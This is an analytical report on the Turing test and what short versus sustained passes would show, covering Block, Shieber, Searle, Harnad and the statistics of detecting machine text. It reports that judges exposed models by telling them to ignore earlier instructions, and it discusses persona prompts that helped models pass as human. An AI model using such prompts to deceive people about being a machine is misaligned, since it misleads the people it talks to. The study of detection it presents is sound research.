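# Passing the Turing test for minutes, hours or indefinitely: what each would show about AI capability

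## What the Turing test is, and what it means to pass it indefinitely

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to be worth arguing over. He called the test the imitation game. For about 75 years no program passed a controlled version. Then language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, began to pass. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, reported a pass in five-minute conversations, and by 2026 a replication had extended the limit to fifteen minutes.

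A *short pass* is success within a fixed limit of minutes or a few hours. A *sustained pass* means remaining indistinguishable from a human over weeks, years or without limit, while the same judges stay free to keep probing. The open question is what a machine would show with a sustained pass that it does not show in five minutes.

### How the game works

Turing began with a parlour game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must say at the end which is which. C types questions and reads typed answers, so C can't judge by voice or appearance. A tries to make C guess wrong, while B tries to help C, and Turing thought she would probably do best by telling the truth. She can protest that she is the woman, but A can type the same thing.

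Turing then put a machine in A's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes B's part. This gives the game its familiar form, in which a machine and a human both claim to be the human and the interrogator has to choose between them. Turing called the hidden parties "witnesses", and experimenters still use the word.

The interrogator may raise almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the machine declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, finds a checkmate, and adds 34957 to 70764. It takes about thirty seconds to do the sum and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred, whereas instant, perfect arithmetic would have revealed that it was a machine. Witnesses may boast of their strength or charm, but the interrogator cannot ask them to demonstrate it.

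Turing admitted that a machine might think very differently from a human and lose the game for that reason, so failure proves little. In an introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland concludes that Turing was offering a criterion for thinking and not a definition of it, meaning that success may be enough to show thinking but isn't necessary for it. Copeland also treats the man-and-woman game as part of the scoring, so a machine does well if interrogators misjudge it as often as they misjudge a man posing as a woman. Most modern experimenters instead report a *win rate*, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human, and compare it with the 50% expected by chance.

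The game with two witnesses is the *three-party test*. Turing described a simpler form in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this *two-party test*, a jury questions one witness at a time and decides whether it is a man or a machine. Each juror judges many times and sometimes meets a real man. Turing said this would stop jurors from answering "machine" every time without thinking. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) traces the idea of facing one hidden opponent to a 1948 report, in which Turing had a weak chess player face either another weak player or a chess program that an operator worked out by hand on paper.

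Jones and Bergen give two reasons to expect the three-party test to be harder for the machine than the two-party test. First, the interrogator can compare the machine with a real human instead of relying on a general idea of how people talk. Second, the interrogator knows that exactly one of the two is human, whereas a two-party judge may call nearly everyone human, or nearly everyone a machine. Judges who call nearly everyone a machine can greatly reduce the machine's chance of passing. At the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, judges in January 2000 took humans for computers ten times and never took a computer for a human. A two-party result thus depends partly on how suspicious the judges were at the start.

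### Two forecasts and no time limit

In his best-known sentence about the game, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would play it so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling which witness was which after five minutes of questions. The machine would therefore fool at least three interrogators in ten.

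The second forecast came in the 1952 broadcast. Newman supposed that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance "with no questions barred". Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years", which means 2052 or later. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, cites this remark to dispute the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. Her correction is fair about the 1950 sentence, since being caught 70% of the time is a modest success, but it simplifies his views a little. In a BBC talk of 1951, Turing thought it probable that by the end of the century people would find it "extremely difficult to guess" whether typed answers came from a man or a machine, which sounds much more like a pass. He seems to have held several opinions about the date, for several versions of the game, and did not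 say how long Newman's match would last.

The figures of 70% and five minutes come from Turing's 1950 forecast and are not a pass mark. In 2014, the organisers of an event on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death used the forecast as their standard when they announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, consider this a misreading, because the forecast was about how well computers would be doing by a certain date. They also point out that Turing never set a duration for the test itself, although all the earlier experiments they reviewed imposed one.

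The time limit probably owes more to contests than to Turing. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) dates the rise of practical Turing tests to the early 1990s, when the Loebner Prize began. A contest with many judges needs a schedule.

The historian of computing Bernardo Gonçalves goes further in *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), arguing that the test has no correct length because Turing kept changing the conditions and meant it as a thought experiment. That may be an overstatement, since Turing mentions using several interrogators and compiling statistics in his 1950 paper, but anyone who wants a time limit still has to choose one.

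The time limits people have set for the test vary widely. Players of the online game *Human or Not?* chatted for two minutes, and Loebner Prize rounds ran from five to twenty-five minutes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's bet that a machine will pass by 2029 specifies two-hour interviews. A test lasting weeks or months would let the judge reconsider the question between conversations. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1992), in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick*, dismisses the "5-minute party trick" and calls for indistinguishability over a lifetime.

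Removing the time limit does not by itself make a Turing test long. When Temtsin and colleagues let interrogators question a machine and a human for as long as they wished, the games lasted about fourteen minutes on average, because the interrogators stopped once they had made up their minds. Testing whether a machine can keep passing for much longer requires judges who have a reason to keep talking.

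### Three things "indefinitely" can mean

Harnad's example is a pen friend. If we had exchanged letters with someone for a lifetime, we would never need to meet them to conclude that they had a mind. Suppose a machine pen friend writes one letter a month for ten years. It could "pass for ten years" in three ways, which require different abilities.

In a single unbroken relationship, the machine writes all 120 letters to the same person. Suppose it mentions a sister in Leeds in the fourth letter, and the correspondent asks how she is in the ninetieth. The machine has to remember the sister and account for changes in her life, such as ageing, moving house or falling out with the family, because a life in which nothing changes is as odd as one that contradicts itself. The machine also has to learn. If the correspondent explains in the second year why one of the machine's favourite arguments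 is mistaken, the machine should not repeat it unchanged in the sixth. Turing anticipated this problem in a 1951 talk that Gonçalves quotes, saying that a merely elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests but would still give itself away by "making the same sort of mistake over and over again".

The pen friend also needs some contact with the world. Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*, asks whether a correspondent would give itself away if it could never comment on the family photographs enclosed with the letters, or if it knew nothing of current events beyond what the letters told it. Today's models can read images and search the news, so they are less likely to be exposed in these ways than a machine was in 2008. But over ten years, the machine must still keep up with the world its correspondent lives in.

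In **endless fresh tests**, the machine writes each of the 120 letters to a different stranger, who replies once, gives a verdict and drops out. No one asks about earlier letters, so a machine that forgot everything after each exchange could do well indefinitely. This arrangement tests breadth and reliability, because among enough strangers there will be a beekeeper, a native speaker of Welsh, someone recently bereaved and someone who types only riddles. A small experiment would probably miss a weakness that appears in one conversation in fifty, but this one would reveal it. However many strangers take part, though, each sees only a short conversation, so the results don't show whether the machine could pass a sustained test.

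**Judges who compare notes.** In the last version, the 120 strangers meet and compare their letters. Each letter may look fine alone, but forty open with the same joke, and the writer mentions a sister in Leeds in some, a brother there in others, and elsewhere claims to have no siblings. The machine now has to vary what it says across conversations or keep one consistent identity with everybody. The judges can also tell each other which tactics work. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games, while the most accurate ones said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its earlier instructions. Few thought to try this, but judges who shared their results would soon do it routinely, and the machine's makers would have to respond with a new version. It would then be fair to ask whether one machine is passing the test or a series of them.

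The evidence is mixed on whether judges get better with experience. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) discusses an experiment in which testers became worse at spotting the AI over time, and raises the concern that repeated exposure biases them. In Jones and Bergen's data, the number of games an interrogator had already played was related to accuracy among paid online participants but not among undergraduates. Neither result comes from judges who were told the right answers and allowed to confer, which is the case that matters most here.

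Harnad's standard, indistinguishable "to anyone and everyone, for a lifetime", combines all three. Passing in only one of them is easier. A lonely or incurious correspondent, for example, might write to a machine for ten years without ever testing it, and the length of the friendship would then be better evidence of the correspondent's loneliness or lack of curiosity than of the machine's ability.

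### What else varies from test to test

Length is only one feature of a Turing test, and some of the others can matter as much. Two tests of the same length may differ so much in other ways that their results can hardly be compared.

The test's difficulty depends partly on the judges. Turing wanted an "average interrogator" in 1950 and said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines. Temtsin and colleagues followed this by excluding people from computer science and philosophy. An expert who knows how language models tend to fail is harder to fool. Incentives also matter, and Turing did not specify them. Someone who can win money for a correct verdict will probably try harder than someone filling two spare minutes. In an *adversarial test*, the organisers tell the judges to identify the machine, and the human witnesses try to help them.

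The result also depends on how the human witnesses behave. Turing's B was supposed to help the interrogator, but Temtsin and colleagues note that players in *Human or Not?* could pretend to be chatbots to mislead the other player. This makes real chatbots harder to identify, even if they are no better at imitating people. The machine's instructions matter too. A *persona prompt* tells a model to play a particular human character in a particular style. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73% with a prompt describing a shy, slangy young person, and 36% without it.

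A text-only test hides the face and the voice, as Turing intended, but it also hides everything else people do besides writing. A machine that passed by text for ten years might therefore still fail by voice. Harnad separates a test of whether a machine can pass for a person by email from a test of whether it can do so in everything a body can do, and he thinks Turing should have meant the second. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* calls for voice and video as well as longer conversations.

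A test's length in minutes is a poor measure of how much the judge gets to see. In a three-party game, the interrogator divides the time between two witnesses, and long answers leave less time for further questions. Jones and Bergen's games had a median of 8 messages in 4.2 minutes. At that pace, a two-hour interview would hold about 230 messages, while ten years of monthly letters, counting both directions, come to 240. The letters would be longer, but the number of turns is about the same. Most of what the decade adds is the time between letters, in which the correspondent forgets things, changes jobs, reads the news and thinks of a better question.

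## Philosophical arguments about whether a longer test proves more

Whether a ten-year Turing test by letter proves more than a five-minute chat depends on what we want to learn. We might want to know what the machine can do, such as whether it can discuss any subject or remember what it was told months earlier. Or we might want to know whether it understands anything it writes, or is conscious. Philosophers have mostly argued about understanding, and few set out to discuss the time limit. The limit still makes a large difference to some of their arguments and none to others.

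### The machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine built to pass an hour-long Turing test. English has a finite vocabulary and people type at a finite speed, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. Block supposes that a large team of programmers lists every conversation in which the second speaker replies sensibly. To keep the replies in character, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might have said. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. When the interrogator answers, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

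The argument then goes:

- Premise 1: This machine could reply sensibly to anything an interrogator typed during the hour, so it would pass.
- Premise 2: The machine is not intelligent. The programmers thought of every reply in advance, and the machine only finds them.
- Conclusion: The capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. It also matters how the machine arrives at its replies.

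Block uses an hour as an example, but he says the programmers could in principle do the same for a test of any given length. If so, a machine could pass for ten years and still have what he calls "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block's argument relies on a lookup table that is possible only in principle. His own rough count allows 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. This doesn't matter to Block, because he is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. If that definition were correct, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction in terms, so Block can refute the definition by describing such a machine coherently. But on Copeland's reading Turing never offered a definition, so Copeland and Proudfoot reply that Turing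 needed his claim to hold only in the actual world, where nobody could build or search such a table.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes that reply but attacks premise 2. Suppose someone had a working computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. A routine program could run the model on every possible input and store the outputs in a table, so nobody would have to think up the replies. The table would then be a sped-up version of the model, and McDermott argues that we should credit it with whatever mental states we credit to the model. He admits that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts it. Still, if a computer model can have a mind, it is hard to say which step of the conversion would remove it.

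McDermott also points out that Block's machine depends on the organisers fixing the time limit in advance and stopping the judges from comparing notes. Without a fixed limit, the table would have no last row. If the judges compared notes, they might notice that the same table governs every conversation. A sustained test with judges who confer would meet neither condition.

### How many words it takes to rule the table out

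The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and asks whether it would fit in the universe. The table needs an entry for everything the interrogator might type. If the interrogator's questions carry *n* bits of information, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of questions, so each extra bit doubles the table. A machine that can store *S* bits can therefore keep up only while *n* is less than about log₂ *S*. Shieber looks for the largest *S* that physics could allow and works forward from there:

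1. Trying to store a bit in a region smaller than about 10⁻³⁵ metres across would make the region collapse into a black hole. At one bit per region of that size, a cubic metre holds 10¹⁰⁵ bits.
2. The part of the universe that could affect any one place is at most 15 billion light years across, which gives a volume below 10⁷⁹ cubic metres.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰.
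4. The base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰ is about 670.
5. English carries only about one bit per character, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. At five characters a word, 670 bits come to roughly 140 words.
6. At a speaking rate of 200 words a minute, that takes about 40 seconds.

A lookup table the size of the universe would run out of stored replies in under a minute of conversation. Even if the physics were wrong and Shieber had underestimated the available storage by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the interrogator would need only about 800 words, or four minutes, to exhaust the table.

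Shieber later tightened this estimate. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) calculates that a table the size of the universe could sustain a conversation for 36.6 seconds. The limit falls to about 27 seconds after allowing for the speed of light, because signals from distant parts of the table would arrive too late for the reply. A machine with a radius of one mile, storing a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could last 5.6 seconds. Shieber's blog post *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds", which fits the one-mile machine better than the universe-sized one.

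How long a table lasts depends on how many words the interrogator uses. Shieber's timings assume someone talking without a pause, so they are a little misleading for real tests. An interrogator who types 40 words a minute needs three and a half minutes to enter 140 words, and also has to read the replies and, in a three-party test, question a second witness. Many five-minute games must end before either witness has received 140 words. But the one-mile machine fails after about 19 words, which almost any game reaches, so five minutes is long enough to exhaust any table that people might actually build.

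A machine could also pass by luck, since typing at random has a tiny probability of producing an hour of good conversation. Shieber proposes sampling to address this, as one might estimate how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at random and counting the hits. Suppose a machine counts as generally capable if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible lines of questioning, and it does so for 75% of *k* lines chosen at random. A machine below the standard would do this well with a probability of less than e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

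This argument supports many tests of a minute or so, each with a new judge, and gives no reason to put special weight on one long test. It also assumes that the questions cover the whole range of possible conversation. Shieber points out that judges who base each question on earlier answers could do better than random sampling. Judges who mostly make small talk will do much worse, because their questions cover only a small part of that range.

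Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's objection, and leaves open whether some other argument against the test succeeds. Gonçalves applies the result to language models and concludes that a machine needs more than memory to sustain an extended conversation. That seems right, but it rules out only machines that rely purely on recall. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a small table with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words and turning people's statements back into questions. He adds that real people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them could have many flaws and still pass. Extra time helps the judge against this kind of machine. ELIZA, for example, rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

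No theorem about what computers cannot compute will rule out a machine passing a test of limited length, because any such conversation has a finite table of replies that a computer could in principle look up. Someone who thinks no machine could ever pass therefore has to claim that the resources needed grow exponentially, so that each further exchange multiplies them instead of just adding to them. Nobody has proved this, and a proof is unlikely. If a compact program kept passing as the length of the conversation doubled repeatedly, that would be good evidence against the claim. The obvious explanation would be that the program has general concepts and some ability to reason and learn, since these would let it produce suitable replies at a tiny fraction of the table's size.

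### A test with no end

Block anticipates the objection that a proper test should have a random length or no limit. He replies that people couldn't pass an unlimited test either, because few could keep going for ninety years and none for five hundred. His imagined critic answers that, death and boredom aside, people have the ability to go on forever, while the lookup table must run out. Block concedes that this is probably true. But he says that to state it, the critic has to talk about memory, motivation and language mechanisms inside the head, and so has already agreed that the inner workings matter.

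He also describes machines that would not run out of conversation. If human memory holds two hundred years of conversation, programmers could join the ends of a thousand-year conversation into a loop, and no human would notice the repetition. Or they could keep adding to the strings while the machine runs, without ever seeing the questions.

A better example is a computer that starts from the position and speed of every particle in your body and works out what your fingers would type. It solves the same equations over and over, so its task does not become unmanageable as the conversation gets longer. Block remarks that if it could imitate someone for an hour, it might do so for a year or a decade with the same equipment. He thought this machine would not be intelligent either, since it would only be calculating the paths of particles. He said something similar about a machine that simulated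 a person's psychology, but Shieber reports that he later thought this claim went too far.

These examples show that even an endless pass would not logically guarantee a mind, but they barely weaken it as evidence of capability. The particle simulator can do everything in writing that you can. If it drafts contracts or consoles a friend as well as you would, it has those abilities, whatever we call the process inside.

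### Better questions or more time

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Turing's test was already hard enough. "I defy anyone to improve upon it," he wrote in a 1985 essay that Shieber quotes. The argument for a short test is that the interrogator may ask about anything, so a machine must be able to handle nearly any question to do well reliably. Shieber's arithmetic shows that it cannot do this by storing replies, so it must have general abilities. A few minutes of well-chosen questions should therefore be enough to reveal whether it has them.

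For decades, experience supported this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reports that leading researchers regarded the Loebner Prize as an embarrassment because no program was close to managing five minutes of decent conversation.

But the argument depends on the questions being good. William Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) takes up Dennett's distinction between "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". In friendly conversation, the judge is an ordinary person with no particular interest in catching the machine out. An aggressive prober is an expert who knows what to look for. Dennett's claim is plausible when the judge is such an expert, but much less plausible for the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's games, most of whom made small talk.

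How the machine became good at the test also matters. The essay *The flawed Turing test* describes a hypothetical machine that was designed to track rats across a city and unexpectedly passes a Turing test. We could rightly conclude that it had wide abilities, because nobody had prepared it for conversation. A machine designed to pass is less impressive, just as students who rehearse the same opera every day show some skill but not a good general education. Language models fall between the two. Their makers did not design them mainly to pass, but did train them on vast amounts of human writing, which is what the test samples. Giving them a persona prompt adds some preparation specific to the test.

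Even a perfect interrogator can't find out in five minutes whether a machine will remember the conversation in three months, or stop making a mistake after several corrections spread over a year. The interrogator can ask about memory and learning, but a machine that has neither may still describe both well. Dennett's argument covers breadth, which a short test can sample, but not abilities that can only be observed over time. The need to observe those abilities is probably the best philosophical reason for making the test longer.

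### Questions that only a human life could prepare you for

The cognitive scientist Robert French thinks the test was too hard to begin with, even at its usual length. An interrogator might invent a word and ask whether it would better suit a breakfast cereal or a firm of solicitors. People have no rule for answering, but their answers are not random, because the sound of the word stirs up associations that they have gathered over a lifetime. An interrogator who had already put the question to a few hundred people would know roughly how humans answer. French's argument is then:

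- Premise 1: A rigorous interrogator can ask questions whose answers depend on subconscious associations.
- Premise 2: Only something with a human body and a human life would have the right associations.
- Conclusion: Only something that had lived as we have could pass, so the test is useless for measuring intelligence in general.

In *Peeking Behind the Screen*, French compares the test to judging people's strength by whether they can lift a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who lifted it would certainly be strong, but no one will, so we would learn nothing about the differences between weak people and strong ones.

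The passes since 2025 do not directly refute French's argument, because he has a rigorous interrogator in mind and most of the judges were not rigorous. But they make premise 2 look doubtful. Embodied people have written a great deal about breakfast cereals, grazed knees and silly names, and a model that learns from their writing probably picks up many of the associations without having a body. Experiments would have to establish how many, and French's argument gives no reason to expect either perfection or failure.

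A longer test makes French's method more powerful. People disagree about made-up words, so one strange answer proves little, and an interrogator would need to ask many such questions before small differences added up. A longer test might expose a machine that could do any job a human can do at a desk, simply because it had never had a childhood. Failing a very long test would then be much weaker evidence about a machine's capability than passing one.

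### Harnad's lifetime and his levels

Harnad objects to trying to catch machines out, because how well a machine fools people doesn't measure scientific progress. In his view, Turing gave AI the goal of producing the full performance capacity of a human being. He uses the example of a pen-friend to argue that we don't consider biology when we judge a human correspondent, so it would be arbitrary to judge a machine differently if its letters were just as good.

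This is why Harnad asks for a test that lasts a lifetime. A capacity is something a person can keep using in circumstances nobody planned, and five minutes shows only a sample of it. Harnad's *Minds, Machines and Turing* sorts tests into levels by how much of a human the machine has to match. The examples in this table are this report's own.

| Level | What the machine must match | Example |
|---|---|---|
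| t1 | A fragment of human ability, or "toy" | Playing chess, or chatting about films |
| T2 | Everything a pen friend can do in words | A lifetime of letters on any subject |
| T3 | Everything a human can do in the world, as a robot | Cooking a meal while arguing about politics |
| T4 | The internal workings too, in fine detail | Having parts that function as brain cells do |
| Beyond T4 | Everything that any observation could detect | Passing a full medical examination |

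Turing's test is at T2. A five-minute game of small talk uses the same equipment but arguably tests something closer to t1, because it covers so little of what a pen friend can do. More time, if the judges use it well, moves the evidence towards a full T2. It cannot provide evidence for T3, because even fifty years of letters would not show whether the writer could tie a shoelace. Harnad would therefore not stop at letters, and someone who wants to know about human-level AI in the physical world should agree.

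A test that lasts a lifetime is impractical, though. The result would come too late to be useful, and until then the machine could still fail. Harnad's criterion works better as a description of what AI researchers are trying to build than as a test that anyone could announce a machine had passed.

### Rapaport on current language models

In a 2026 assessment, Rapaport applies several of these arguments to the systems that have passed. He divides judges into the "credulous", who take a language model for intelligent based on ordinary conversation, and the "incredulous", who know what intelligence requires and check for it. He thinks language models have passed with the first group but not with the second. He would rather ask whether any system has passed consistently, in many tests with many judges, than whether one has passed "the" Turing test.

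One of his examples suggests that a longer conversation may even help the machine. A user talked to ELIZA while pretending to be Hamlet. Towards the end, the program repeated an earlier remark, which happened to take on a new meaning in its new context, and the user exclaimed, "How interesting! I never thought of that!" Longer conversations produce more of these accidents. A credulous judge may mistake them for insight and grow more confident with each month of friendly conversation, despite gaining hardly any new evidence.

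Rapaport then lists eighteen things that a machine would need in order to satisfy an incredulous judge. A judge can check some of them in minutes, including whether it copes with ungrammatical sentences and asks questions of its own. Others need time:

- remembering what people have told it, and what it used to believe before changing its mind
- making plans, and noticing whether they are working
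- acting on its own initiative
- learning new things about the world and about language from experience

Rapaport thought in January 2026 that language models lacked most of what is on this shorter list, and called them "reactive only". That description is no longer fair, since models now work as agents that plan and carry out long software tasks. Some of his sources were already old. For example, he cites a 2023 article for the claim that ChatGPT had no memory of past conversations, although he also cites the memory feature that OpenAI announced in 2024. In a footnote he allows that models improve almost daily and may already do some of what he says they cannot, and he offers the list as a set of research goals. The list holds up much better as a guide to what a long test should look for than as a judgment of what models lack.

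### Understanding, however long the test

The length of the test matters to the arguments so far because they concern what a machine can do. It has no bearing on the philosopher John Searle's argument in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), which concerns understanding. Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. Notes in Chinese come in through a slot. The person matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other characters and passes them back, and the readers outside think a native speaker wrote the replies.

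- Premise 1: By following the rules, the person could give replies as good as a native speaker's.
- Premise 2: The person doesn't understand Chinese.
- Premise 3: A computer running a program does nothing more than this, since it too handles symbols by their shape according to rules.
- Conclusion: Running a program, however good the replies, is not enough for understanding.

In John Searle's Chinese room argument, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese notes by following a rule book. None of the argument's premises depends on how long the exchange lasts. After forty years of notes, the person would know which characters tend to follow which, but would still have no way to discover that one of them means "rice". Critics have often replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, book and room. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and work outdoors,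 and would still not understand a word. A longer exchange would not settle this disagreement.

In *There is Only One Mind/Body Problem*, Harnad contrasts a book, whose words are about things only because readers interpret them that way, with a mind, whose thoughts are about things in their own right. He considers the suggestion that a machine able to write as our pen friend "till doomsday" would surely belong with the minds. Searle's Chinese room is meant to show that it might belong with the books. If the problem is that the machine's symbols have no connection with the things they stand for, then moving from T2, the written test, to T3, which also requires eyes and hands, might help, but making the written test longer would not.

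Shieber calls Searle's position an article of faith, too vague to argue against. Rapaport sidesteps it by arguing that we don't examine people's neurons before deciding that they are intelligent, and have no better reason to let a language model's inner workings settle the matter. The socially important questions are whether people treat the machine as intelligent, which they already do, and whether they can trust what it tells them. This is close to Turing's own attitude. It is less helpful for deciding whether a machine can suffer, where it matters a great deal whether the appearance is correct.

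A longer pass could bear on understanding indirectly. The philosopher James Moor argued in the 1970s that passing the test is evidence of intelligence and does not have to be proof, and Shieber recasts this as an inference to the best explanation. On that view, a longer pass is stronger evidence because it eliminates rival explanations. A few dozen words are enough to rule out any lookup table that people could build, and ELIZA's tricks stop being convincing within an afternoon. But the inference will only persuade someone who thinks that a machine could understand. For Searle, skilful symbol-matching without understanding remains a possible explanation however long the machine keeps passing.

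## How the chance of detection grows with time

A judge who does only slightly better than chance after one conversation can be almost certain after a few hundred, as long as each conversation brings fresh evidence. This is the main statistical argument for a longer Turing test. The number of conversations needed depends on how differently the machine and the human talk.

### Measuring the difference

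Statisticians measure such a difference with the *total variation distance*, or TV. Write H(x) for the probability that a human witness produces the transcript x, and M(x) for the probability that the machine produces it. Then

TV = ½ Σ |H(x) − M(x)|

where the sum covers every possible transcript. TV is 0 if the human and the machine produce every transcript with the same probability, and 1 if no transcript could come from both.

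The best possible judge guesses human or machine, whichever was more likely to produce the transcript. If half the witnesses are machines, this judge is right with probability ½ + TV/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine transcripts. Suppose the judge asks what the witness had for breakfast and notices only whether the answer fits on one line. Humans give one-line answers 55% of the time and the machine 45%. TV is then ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, so no judge who uses only this information can be right more than 55% of the time.

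Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, applies the same limit to software that tries to detect AI-written essays, and points out that an interrogator has an advantage over such software. The software has to judge a finished essay, while an interrogator can increase TV by choosing questions that humans and machines answer differently. An extra hour of conversation never lowers the best judge's accuracy, since the judge could ignore it, but an hour of small talk may raise it little or not at all.

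Real judges usually fall short of the limit. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed people pairs of short answers, one by a human and one by GPT-5, to questions about a story. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors identified the source with 92.5% accuracy. The human judges beat chance but missed much of this evidence. A machine may therefore pass because there is no difference to find, in which case more time won't help, or because the judge missed a difference that more time may well reveal.

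### How a small edge builds up

Suppose that a judge reaches a verdict on each hour of conversation, that each verdict is right 55% of the time, independently of the others, and that the judge goes with the majority. After *n* hours, the expected number of right verdicts exceeds half by 0.05*n*, with a standard deviation of about 0.5√*n*. The excess grows faster than the standard deviation, so the majority becomes more reliable with time. It is right 95% of the time once the excess reaches about 1.645 standard deviations, which takes about 270 hours.

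A judge whose hourly verdicts are right 60% of the time needs about 65 hours. At 51%, the judge needs about 6,800 hours, or more than nine years at two hours a day. Halving the judge's edge over chance roughly quadruples the time needed.

The calculation assumes that the judge is equally good at recognising humans and machines. A judge who recognises 70% of humans and 40% of machines is also right 55% of the time on average, but by majority vote this judge would call nearly every witness human. To tell machines from humans, the judge would have to notice reaching the verdict "human" less often with some witnesses than with others.

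### Two theorems about AI-written text

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in order to detect AI-written text, and at first seemed to disagree about whether anyone could. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on any detector's AUROC. This is the probability that the detector rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. The limit is

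AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

With a TV of 0.2, even the best detector scores at most 0.68. The researchers argued that TV shrinks as models improve, so reliable detection becomes steadily harder. They could not measure TV directly because there are too many possible texts. Instead, they sorted words and word fragments into five groups and compared sequences of groups. By this measure, larger versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, were closer to human writing.

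The theorem also applies to the three-party test. A judge who asks both witnesses the same questions compares one human text with one machine text, so the judge's accuracy equals the AUROC. At a TV of 0.1, the best two-party judge is right 55% of the time, and the best three-party judge is right at most 59.5% of the time. This supports Jones and Bergen's view that direct comparison makes the test harder for the machine.

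Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a detector often has more than one text to work with. Someone who suspects a social media account of being a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between *n* human posts and *n* machine posts approaches 1 exponentially:

TV over *n* samples ≈ 1 − e^(−*nI*)

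Here *I* depends on how much the two sources differ, and is above zero unless they are identical. In one of the paper's experiments with GPT-2, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

The two theorems are compatible because the first limits what anyone can learn from one sample, while the second describes what happens as samples accumulate. For a single-sample TV of δ, Chakraborty and colleagues say the number of samples needed grows like 1/δ², which matches the 270 hours and 65 hours above. It is safer to treat this as an upper limit on the samples needed, because a judge can detect some machines sooner. Suppose a machine talks exactly like a human in 90% of hours and says something no human would say in the other 10%. Its TV is also 0.1, but a judge has a 95% chance of catching it within 29 hours.

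Later work has extended both results. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) covers machine text that is partly human-like. If half of the text is indistinguishable from human writing, the detector's edge halves and it needs about four times as much text. By the same reasoning, a judge who spends nine-tenths of a test on uninformative small talk would need about a hundred times as much conversation, unless the judge knows which parts to ignore.

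A longer conversation gives a judge no more evidence if the machine's output doesn't differ from a person's. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved that training a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) can make *k* tokens of its output nearly impossible to tell from the real documents it imitates. The judge in their proof is a program of limited complexity that reads those *k* tokens. The size of model needed grows only polynomially with *k*, which counts against the idea that each further exchange must multiply the resources a machine needs. But this judge can't ask questions, while an interrogator can ask about something the training documents never covered.

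### Surviving one hour after another

A single bad slip may also expose a machine, such as contradicting its earlier claim to have a sister. Survival analysis, which statisticians developed to study deaths and mechanical breakdowns, fits this case better than adding up small clues. Its central quantity is the *hazard*, which here means the chance that a machine undetected so far will be detected in the next hour.

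If the hazard is constant, the chance of survival falls by the same proportion in every equal period. A machine with a 90% chance of going undetected for two hours has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of lasting 24 hours of conversation and about a 1 in 10²³ chance (0.9⁵⁰⁰) of lasting 1,000 hours. For a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 hours, it would need a 99.86% chance of lasting two hours. A trial of short conversations would have to be impractically large to distinguish 99.86% from 99%.

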